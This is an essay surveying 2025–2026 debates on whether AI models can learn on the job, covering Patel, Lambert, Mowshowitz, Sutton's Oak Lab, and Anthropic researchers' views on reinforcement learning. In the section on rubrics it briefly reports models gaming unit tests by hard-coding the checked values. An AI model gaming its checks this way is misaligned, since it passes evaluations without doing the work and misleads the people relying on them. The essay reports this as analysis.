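Patel's 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares how much information models store from their context and from their training text. Models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and store numbers for each token to use later. In Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, these numbers take up 320 kilobytes per token, so a context of a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, over twice as much as the model's weights. Training stores about 0.075 bits per token, or 35 million times less. That is one reason a model can quote its prompt exactly but can reproduce its training text only roughly.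 Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle to learning on the job.

Models also tend to get worse as the context fills up. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use longer ones.

Whether a job fits in a model's context depends heavily on its material. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimated that everything he had written on his blog came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in some models' context in 2025. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so Patel's editor would fill that space within a morning.

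### The replies from Lambert and Mowshowitz

On his blog, Interconnects, Lambert answered Patel's June essay. He argued that Patel had described a systems problem, which better software around the model would solve without a new way of learning. He thought AI systems would learn continually without copying how people learn, just as engineers built airliners without copying birds.

Lambert's main reason was that models are very good at using context but hardly anyone supplies it. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant material from their job into a form a model could easily read, and he hadn't tried it with his own articles. Companies were already giving models memory across chats and connecting them to people's work data. He expected these systems to handle context better in 2026, but thought they might not feel quick to adapt until 2027.

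Lambert and Patel disagree about how much of what an employee learns can be recorded. Lambert's half a million tokens are mostly finished articles. An editor also knows why one version was better than another, and software can't retrieve those reasons if nobody wrote them down. A company could also record drafts, corrections and reactions, which would help Lambert's case, but the model would then need much more context.

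Lambert raised a broader objection in June 2026, in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He compared the focus on continual learning to spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. He wrote that solving continual learning might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods were certain to produce extremely transformative models. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but he thought comparing models with people showed what AGI still needs. He added that if models are this useful without human-like learning, models that have it will be "far scarier and wilder".

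Zvi Mowshowitz went through Patel's June essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He wasn't convinced even by the saxophone analogy, because the notes can run to millions of tokens, the teacher can build tools for the student, and the teacher can bring the same student back in exactly the same state any number of times. He also suggested fixes for Patel's complaints. Patel could save examples of his rewriting and add them to each new session, and Claude Code could record the reason for an improvement in the code itself, as human programmers do.

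The saved examples are a good answer on style, because Patel had already seen a few rewritten paragraphs work. But somebody still has to choose the examples and notice when they are out of date, which a good employee does without being asked.

Mowshowitz also thought Patel was comparing very unequal investments. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency, while Patel's hundred hours are two and a half weeks of full-time work. A company that put as much into one AI role as it does into a person could train a specialized model and build tools for it. Mowshowitz added that businesses would reorganize around whatever models can do, so even models that never learn on the job could transform the economy.

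### Agents that keep their own notes

Much of the research in 2026 tried to make agents do this work themselves. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) is about adapting the software around a model, such as its memory and tools, without changing its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers many methods in which agents build up memories or libraries of reusable skills.

The most direct evidence for Lambert's view comes from *Learning on the Job* (2026), which tested agents with frozen weights. The feedback they got during ordinary work was enough for them to learn from. Their stored lessons also helped a different model (in Patel's terms, the next student did benefit from the notes), so an organization could pass one agent's experience on to another. However, the result applies to lessons that an agent can store outside its weights, which is less demanding than learning to understand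 Patel's taste as an editor does over six months.

Notes can also do harm. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues whose title states the finding, "Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs", and another about failures caused by stored skills. Patel's complaint about summaries applies here too, because a model that keeps rewriting its notes has many chances to drop or distort something. The title of *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) suggests that researchers now treat forgetting as a problem for agents that keep notes as well.

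### Changing the weights

The other approach is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on what it encountered at work. Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have fixed the problems models had with Patel's podcast chores in 2025, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to use.

One drawback of fine-tuning a model for a whole job is that training it on one task can damage its other skills, because the same weights hold everything it knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, who co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually, considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

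The second drawback is that changing the weights takes far more data than one session provides. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), he doubted that sample efficiency had improved much in recent years and thought companies had mostly found more and better data. One reader objected that such comparisons judge models by how well they predict text, a task people would do terribly at, and that learning a language from a prompt would be a fairer test. That is a reasonable point about in-context learning, but what a model learns in context doesn't last.

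Patel's preferred remedy, on-policy self-distillation, tries to move what a model has learned in context into its weights:

1. A model works with someone for, say, a week, and keeps the whole week in its context. This copy becomes the teacher.
2. A fresh copy without that context, the student, attempts similar work.
3. At each token the student writes, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to possible next tokens.
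4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the student gives a certain stock phrase a 30% chance, while the teacher has seen Patel delete it several times and gives it 1%. Training then makes the student less likely to use the phrase. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might give it one score for the whole task. The student also doesn't have to memorize the week's transcript, so training is less likely to overwrite its other skills. But if the teacher has learned the wrong things about Patel's taste, training makes those errors permanent in the student.

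Patel also described a more speculative idea he calls dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its work and practises in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. For each step in a real game it played dozens of simulated ones, and after two hours with a new game it would probably beat a human novice.

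### Merging what the copies learn

If models could learn on the job, a company could combine what all the copies of its model had learned, which human workers cannot do. One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. Patel wrote in June 2025 that such a model might soon become superintelligent without any further improvement in algorithms. He expected slow progress at first because models lacked continual learning, then a sudden jump once they gained it.

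By December he expected the jump to be less sudden. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers were still improving. He thought companies would release a first version in 2026, rivals would soon copy it, and human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot but the millionth would seldom see anything the others had missed. One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that this might be true of consulting but not of AI research, where even the billionth copy could find something important.

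Merging also has the same data problem as fine-tuning. Cursor can combine experience from all its users because they all teach the model the same thing. But knowledge of how one firm's departments work together is useful only in that firm, and few examples of it exist.

### Whether automated research would find the fix

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with most of the June essay. Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028 because he thought automated AI research would bring such advances forward. *AI 2027* describes this kind of learning developing gradually. OpenBrain fine-tunes its model on new data every week and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work, until a more elegant method replaces this one in mid-2027.

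Greenblatt also expected AI research to be fully automated before models matched the best human learners. He reasoned that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon use 10^27 in a single training run, about 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same data and computation, a run of that size would produce a vastly superhuman model almost at once. He thought it more likely that models would make up for inefficient learning with large amounts of data, computing power and practice.

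One of Patel's readers called the plan circular because it relies on systems that can't learn like people to discover how people learn. It isn't strictly circular, since AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove without learning mathematics as they do, and a search for better training methods might work in the same way. The objection is stronger if finding a better method requires the abilities that models lack. Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI experiments within a few years, which would make ideas much easier to test, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

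The reply is most convincing for sample efficiency, because an automated researcher could test that on unfamiliar games thousands of times a day. The ability to learn a job over six months is much harder to test. Unless someone can simulate the workplace well, each trial takes six months, no matter how fast the automated researcher runs.

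## Richard Sutton's case that language models are a dead end

Patel hopes companies can add on-the-job learning to LLMs. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told him in September 2025 that companies should start from a different kind of system. Sutton's position surprised many listeners, because people who believe in scaling up LLMs often cite one of his essays in support.

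### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried for decades to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly searched through enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical models did better than programs containing knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge always helps at first but progress then levels off, while search and learning can keep using the extra computing power that becomes available as computing gets cheaper.

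Sutton told Patel that LLMs only partly fit the "bitter lesson". They combine a simple training method with a huge amount of computing, but he said that training on text also puts in lots of human knowledge, and that the supply of text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would make LLMs another example of the lesson.

The essay supports both readings. The methods that were outperformed in its examples relied mostly on knowledge that researchers had built in by hand, whereas an LLM learns grammar and facts by a general method. But Sutton also wrote that he wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and an LLM starts out with a great deal of what people have discovered.

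### Goals and ground truth

Sutton's argument in the interview has roughly four steps:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he took from the computer scientist John McCarthy.
2. An agent can learn only if something shows it whether it was right. Sutton calls this ground truth. For an action it is the reward that follows, and for a prediction it is what happens next.
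3. An LLM learns to predict what a person would say. Predicting words doesn't change the world, so it isn't a goal, and the world never shows the model that it said the wrong thing.
4. Prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth. Without a truth to check it against, what an LLM has learned doesn't count as prior knowledge, so it is a poor base for learning from experience.

Patel disputed the third step, saying that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, meaning that it won't change. Patel said that a model does exactly this when it trains on text, predicting the next token and adjusting when it is surprised. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world sends back.

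Patel has the stronger argument about training. Text contains replies as well as questions, and the output of programs as well as their code, so training does correct a model's guesses about what comes next. Sutton is right that the weights stop changing after training, but Patel had already written about that gap, and it doesn't show that the model learned nothing useful from the text.

The first step is also open to question. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it reasonable to think a different design might work better, but called it absurd to say LLMs aren't intelligent and have no goals. One of his readers noted that McCarthy's definition doesn't require the goals to be the agent's own, since a servant can be intelligent in pursuing someone else's.

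### The agent Sutton wants

Sutton's alternative is an agent that lives in an endless stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and learns to act so that the rewards increase. The reward might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. The agent has four parts:

- The policy chooses what to do in the current situation.
- The value function, which Sutskever also discussed, estimates how well things are going.
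- Perception builds the agent's sense of where it is now.
- The transition model predicts what will happen if the agent does something.

Sutton trains the value function by temporal difference learning, which he invented. In a game where the only reward is the final result, the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (V(s′) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from one position, V(s′) is the estimate from the next, and α is the step size, which sets how far each correction goes. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a bishop and then raises its estimate to 70%. The rise of 20 points reinforces the capture immediately. If α is 0.1, the program also raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. Sutton thinks the founder of a start-up learns the same way, because each sign of progress reinforces the steps that led to it, years before any payout.

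Patel doubted that rewards carry enough information for learning a whole job, with its clients and office habits. Sutton answered that the agent learns mainly by training its transition model on everything it senses. His example was Patel's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton for the interview. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Training beforehand therefore can't cover everything a particular agent will meet, and the agent has to learn as it goes.

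He calls his full design OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that the agent keeps up until it reaches some stopping point. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes how he explained OaK at MIT, using a video of a baby with toys. The baby notices a sound, sets itself the problem of making the toy repeat it, and finds a way. In OaK, that way of acting becomes an option, and the agent adds its consequences to the transition model. The agent can then plan in larger steps and look for new problems. Sutton admitted that he had no large-scale examples, because OaK needs reliable continual learning, which nobody has yet.

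### Squirrels and seal hunters

When Patel said that children start by imitating, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples. In his view, supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right output for each example, doesn't happen in nature. He set school aside as a special case, since squirrels learn all about the world without it.

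Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has studied how skills pass between generations. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could reason them all out, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but he regarded copying as a small addition to trial and error. He thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain what humans can do and squirrels can't, such as going to the moon. A reader of Mowshowitz's critique thought the conversation would have gone better if Sutton had said early on that infants were his model of intelligence.

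Sutton and Patel also meant different things by imitation. Sutton made his meaning clearer in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say so. Javed, Sutton's former student, added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. So Henrich's hunters imitate in Patel's sense, because they learn from their elders what to do, but not in Sutton's, because they have to find the movements themselves.

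This supports Sutton's view of infants but has little bearing on LLMs. An LLM's examples and output are both text, so it can copy the examples directly in a way that no child can. This difference doesn't necessarily make it a worse learner.

### Starting from a language model

Patel kept asking why an LLM couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. A model trained on a lot of text gets some answers right, he said, and reinforcement learning can then reward those. Sutton first answered that an LLM has no real prior knowledge. When Patel asked again, Sutton said that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle but always had been in practice, because researchers become attached to it and lose to people with more scalable methods.

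That is a much weaker objection, because it concerns the habits of researchers rather than what an LLM can learn. Later in the interview, Sutton called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it needn't apply to the next 70 years.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel tried to state Sutton's case better than he had during the recording. He wrote that companies use most of an LLM's computing power to run it, and that it learns nothing while it runs. He added that training it takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, and that people produce both the text and the later training tasks. His argument about scaling is clearer than Sutton's, but it leaves out goals, which Sutton had called the essence of intelligence, and ends with the point that LLMs don't learn on the job, which Patel had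 been writing about since June.

Patel's reply has a similar gap, because it misses a point Sutton had already made in the interview. Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, since the model makes a guess and gets a reward according to how good it was. But a different chess move leads to a different position, while the next word of a training text is the same whatever the model guesses, so predicting text gives a model no practice in choosing between consequences.

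Patel made a better argument, independent of that comparison, when he asked whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. It clearly does, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Random typing with 26 letters and a space would produce a particular 20-character line about once in 4 × 10^28 attempts. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts produces successes that training can reward.

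Sutton and Patel both cited DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo began with human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and became stronger. Sutton takes this as evidence for learning from experience alone. Patel replied that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so human data hadn't held it back enough to matter. Unlike most tasks, Go produces a useful signal even from random play, because one player always wins, whereas two random attempts at a proof both fail.

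Patel borrowed Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. He argued that fossil fuel will run out, but that nobody could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without it.

### Whether reinforcement learning supplies the goal

The third step of Sutton's argument describes a model that has only learned to predict text, but AI companies then reward their models for correct answers and working code. Patel pointed out that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics was different because it means working out the consequences of known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover what its actions do.

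He went further in a talk in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention: a system tries different things, tests them and keeps what works. Ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. A valid proof or a successful program run can provide it, and Sutton listed Claude Code, which runs on an LLM, among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". If an LLM with tests can make true discoveries, then on tasks with a checkable result the model does have a goal and a ground truth, and what it learned from text was a good enough starting point.

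Sutton and Javed's remaining objection is that people still have to build the tasks. Javed asked Sequoia's hosts who would produce the training data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. His example was a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. A company would have to hire experts to work out the right data, whereas an agent that learned from its own flights could collect the data itself. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, replied that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and that this works. Javed agreed that simulators are useful, but said that engineers have to keep correcting them when they don't match real roads. He wants agents to build and correct their own simulators.

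Sutton also said, too strongly, that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero, which Patel had mentioned to him in 2025, does this in Atari games. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has found for itself. GPT-6 Astra's success at the games in ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a system built on an LLM can learn from the consequences of its actions, at least within one session.

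Sutton's view of generalization is harder to test, because his answers to Patel make it hard to think of a result that would count against it. He told Patel that nothing in the training method makes a network generalize well, and that when LLMs do, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel cited the Olympiad problems as a counterexample. Sutton said there might be only one way to solve them all, in which case finding it isn't generalization. Patel then mentioned programming, where many solutions work and models increasingly choose ones that developers like, and Sutton again credited people. He also complained that nobody knows exactly what LLMs have seen in training.

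### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the company's long-term goal is to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

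Sutton was more generous to LLMs on the Sequoia podcast than when he spoke to Patel. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and guessed that skilful use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge. Javed said companies could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was only about models not learning afterwards. This is close to Patel's position, but Javed doesn't think anyone can convert an existing model into one that keeps learning. Oak Lab's algorithms learn how to learn while they take in knowledge, so a company would have to use them to train a model from scratch.

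One of the main ideas is to give each weight in a network its own step size. For a simple system that predicts from a weighted sum of inputs, the correction to weight i is:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ × error × xᵢ

Suppose the system predicts rain from air pressure and a coin toss. If both inputs have the same step size α, every error also changes the coin's weight, so the system keeps learning noise. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD raises αᵢ when successive corrections to a weight agree and lowers it when they cancel out, so the coin's weight almost stops changing. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Oak Lab's first research post extends this to neural networks. In the company's tests, the new version learned the real pattern, while the standard training method also learned the noise.

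To prevent catastrophic forgetting, Sutton would combine small step sizes, which should also protect old knowledge, with continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights, because networks otherwise lose their initial randomness and gradually become unable to learn.

The evidence so far comes from small problems. A year before Oak Lab, *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) was still applying the step-size idea to linear systems, which are far simpler than an LLM. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones before they do better, and thinks large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. If he is right, the lack of impressive results in 2026 isn't much evidence against him, but investors have to take the idea largely on trust. *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment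 from Radical Ventures* (Nichols, 2026) reported in December that Sequoia was one of those investors, so the podcast's hosts weren't disinterested. David Silver, another former student of Sutton's and the researcher behind AlphaGo, had left DeepMind in January to found his own company (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

Sutton rejects LLMs but doesn't forecast a long timeline. He hopes for vastly better continual learning within a couple of years, and Javed thinks the 20-watt agent could be possible in five to ten. Sutton supported Javed's estimate by calculating that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years. An agent that will need 20 watts then would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Over five years, efficiency would improve tenfold, and better algorithms would have to provide the rest of the improvement.

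## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is enough

Sutton accepted that an LLM can make real discoveries when a proof checker or a set of tests evaluates its attempts. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic think that reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked this way is enough to automate most office work, without the new kind of learner that Sutton wants.

### Douglas and Bricken's case

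In the pair's first interview with Patel, in 2024, Douglas blamed the weakness of agents on unreliability. By the second, in May 2025, he was working on scaling up reinforcement learning, and he told Patel that his earlier diagnosis was probably wrong. He said models could handle very hard problems if they had a narrow problem definition and good feedback, but struggled with vague tasks that took a lot of exploring. Bricken still thought reliability was the main problem.

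Douglas said the biggest change in the past year was that reinforcement learning had finally worked in language models. He said it could bring models to the level of human experts if they got the right feedback, though he thought the evidence was conclusive only for mathematics and competitive programming. Companies had previously relied on people's choices between pairs of answers, but people are poor judges and tend, for example, to prefer longer answers. Checking whether a maths solution is correct or a program passes its tests gives a much cleaner signal. Douglas thought this was partly why models had improved faster at software engineering than at anything else.

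Douglas expected the rest to be mostly a matter of computing power and effort. Patel recalled Amodei saying that companies were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for a model, while the base model cost hundreds of millions. Douglas explained that companies wanted to get the algorithm right before spending more, just as it can make sense to delay a space mission until faster ships exist. He attributed many of the remaining weaknesses to priorities. He said researchers had worked on contest mathematics because they found it impressive, and nobody at the companies cared much whether a model could build a spreadsheet. When Patel asked about a model doing his taxes, Douglas said it depended on whether someone at a laboratory cared enough, and guessed that a person-month of work would solve that kind of task.

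This led to their boldest claim, that present algorithms could automate white-collar work without further improvement, given enough of the right data. Bricken said this automation would be worth doing even if companies had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 people each earn $60,000 a year doing a job, their wages total $6 billion, so spending $100 million on training tasks for that job would equal about six days of wages.

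### The training loop

One common version of the method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 as "group relative policy optimization", works like this:

1. The software gives the model a task that has a checker, such as a maths problem with a known answer.
2. The model makes several attempts, each with its own chain of thought. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
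3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. DeepSeek's version also divides these scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The table leaves out this division.

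| Right answers out of 8 | Average reward | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time. Developers therefore need tasks at many levels of difficulty. Douglas said researchers had used the MATH benchmark for so long because its five levels let them see steady progress, and that the much harder FrontierMath became useful only once models had mastered MATH.

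### One reward for a long attempt

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gets very little information from each attempt. A right-or-wrong check provides at most one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits, even though an attempt may be 100,000 tokens long. Bricken contrasted this with pretraining, where the model gets a signal at every token. If the model had given the correct token a 1% chance, seeing it provides 6.6 bits.

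The loop also gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including any wrong steps the model took before it found the answer. These errors in credit average out over many attempts, but each attempt takes computing power, and longer tasks take more.

Patel thought people learn more from failure than models do, because they notice where they went wrong. Bricken doubted it, recalling that he had spent hours lost in university proofs and learned what he should have done only when he asked a teaching assistant. He thought models could also learn long tasks as people do, by practising the hard parts separately. Douglas accepted that some feedback can't be sped up, since biology experiments have to wait for cells to grow, but he expected companies to run most other tasks in parallel.

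Douglas said a company can either pay people to break a task into steps and give feedback on each, or pay for more computing power and "keep letting the monkey hit the typewriter" until an attempt succeeds. In May 2025 companies were spending far more on computing power. Patel found this odd, because every copy of a model can use a skill the company teaches it, so it should be worth paying more to teach a model than to teach a person. Douglas expected the balance to change. By December Patel was describing a supply chain of firms that build training tasks.

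### Work that no program can check

Douglas thought an AI was more likely to do Nobel Prize-winning work than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because much of the work behind a scientific discovery produces results that people can check along the way, while nobody can write a test for a great novel.

Companies can instead use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading answers. Douglas cited OpenAI research in which doctors wrote medical questions along with criteria such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk. The models answered very well and could also apply the criteria well enough to do the grading. As a rule of thumb, he thought a model could apply any criteria that an ordinary person could. Judging whether something is a wonderful work of art was harder. A friend of his at another company had tried to teach models to write well and had trouble hiring writers with good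 enough taste.

A rubric works only if judging an answer is easier than producing one, and if the model can't score well without doing good work. Models find ways around even precise checks. Douglas described some that worked out which values a unit test checked for and wrote them into the code. A rubric in plain language is much easier to game, because an answer can mention everything on the list and still be useless.

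### Patel's objection to training skill by skill

In December 2025 Patel argued that AI companies' own spending counted against short timelines. The companies were paying for tasks that trained models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet in Excel. People can learn such programs on the job, without first practicing every one they might need. Patel reasoned that if models will soon learn the same way, the money is wasted, and if they won't, AGI isn't near.

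Patel quoted Beren Millidge on companies paying people with doctorates and medical degrees for examples of their reasoning. Millidge had compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote experts' knowledge directly into code. He had moved his timeline slightly later because models seemed to need so many examples. Patel saw the same weakness in robotics. People need very little practice to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware must be good enough. Yet companies were collecting data in a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

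Patel also described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. Patel didn't dispute this, but he objected that nobody would build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. People do a hundred such tasks a day, and they change from day to day.

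This is a good reply to the argument from wages. Spending $100 million makes sense for a task that 100,000 people share, but even a month of one person's work is too much for a judgment that one biologist makes for only a few weeks. Douglas and Bricken's argument extends to the biologist's job only if skills transfer from the tasks companies train on to the ones they don't.

Douglas expected reinforcement learning to produce more general skills as companies used more of it. GPT-2-era models, he said, were good mainly at what people had fine-tuned them for, but GPT-4 was trained on so many things that it beat smaller specialist models at their own tasks. As early evidence, he cited a version of Claude that searches other models for hidden bad behaviour. It had found the flaw in a test model that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately corrupted, although nobody had trained it for such work.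 Bricken was more cautious. Models had learned to back up and try another approach when they got stuck, but he thought that in May 2025 this wasn't yet "generalizing incredibly well".

Patel's either-or argument is weaker than his point about the biologist. A company that expects a human-like learner in three years still has customers who will pay for Excel skills now, and it can use the money to build the learner. It may also be unsure which approach will work and want to try both. So the spending shows that companies didn't expect such a learner within months, but it is weak evidence about the next five years.

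He also pointed out that reinforcement learning had no public scaling trend like the one for pretraining. Toby Ord had estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation. Even a $1 million training run, scaled up that much, would cost $1 trillion at constant prices. Models improved a great deal in 2026 without spending close to that level, so either the estimate was too pessimistic or most of the gain came from something else, such as better pretraining.

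### The evidence from mathematics and computer use

Douglas's claim about clean rewards has held up best in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, gives details of the Navier–Stokes solution. The company ran 10,000 agents on an unreleased model, and they produced 130 billion tokens. Patel estimated that this was like one person thinking full time for 4,000 years. Brown said that dividing the work among agents is less efficient than letting one think for longer, because no single agent has the whole context, but it avoids waiting years for an answer.

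These results also bear on an objection Patel raised in May 2025. Researchers at Tsinghua University had found that a base model, given enough attempts, could solve as many problems as a reasoning model. Patel suggested that reinforcement learning might only make good answers more frequent, without adding any new ability. Douglas replied that those experiments probably used little reinforcement learning, and that DeepMind's game-playing programs had gone far beyond human knowledge with only a clean reward to learn from. Bricken added that real tasks mostly require a model to take sensible actions more often.

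The objection matters less when a model solves a famous open problem. Any language model would eventually produce the proof by chance given enough attempts, but nobody could run that many. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to reinforcement learning, because OpenAI says Astra also draws on years of work on pretraining.

Within mathematics, ability has transferred from contest problems, which usually have short answers that a program can compare with a key, to open problems, which need long arguments that nobody has written before. Some of the ability extends to neighbouring fields too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions two open problems in theoretical physics that Claude Fable 5.2 solved. But people can check proofs and calculations rigorously, so these results are weak evidence about work that has no such check. Progress is uneven even between two checkable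 fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167.

Computer use has also gone roughly as Douglas argued it would. He saw no fundamental difference between operating a computer and writing software, except that the feedback was slightly harder to set up for computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

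Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe similar progress in Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the model has to plan ahead and click the right things on the screen. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Their training data probably included a lot about the game, so Epoch AI also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games there at the hardest setting, while the best human players win about 95%.

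### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It consists of 240 projects, most from online freelance platforms, in areas such as design, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's original brief and files and must produce the finished work. Reviewers then count how often the result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered, a judgment no program can make.

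When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and earned $1,720, according to Scale AI, which helped create the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, over 16 times the best score a year earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The rise is strong evidence that this kind of training also helps with tasks that have no automatic check, but weaker evidence that models have acquired a professional's judgment. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions in 2025 were not good enough for a client. Many others had problems that a program could detect, such as missing files, empty folders or videos that broke off early. An agent that fixed every failure except poor quality could have scored up to about 55%, or less if some of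 the projects with missing files were also poor. Some of the rise to 41.3% could therefore have come from finishing jobs properly.

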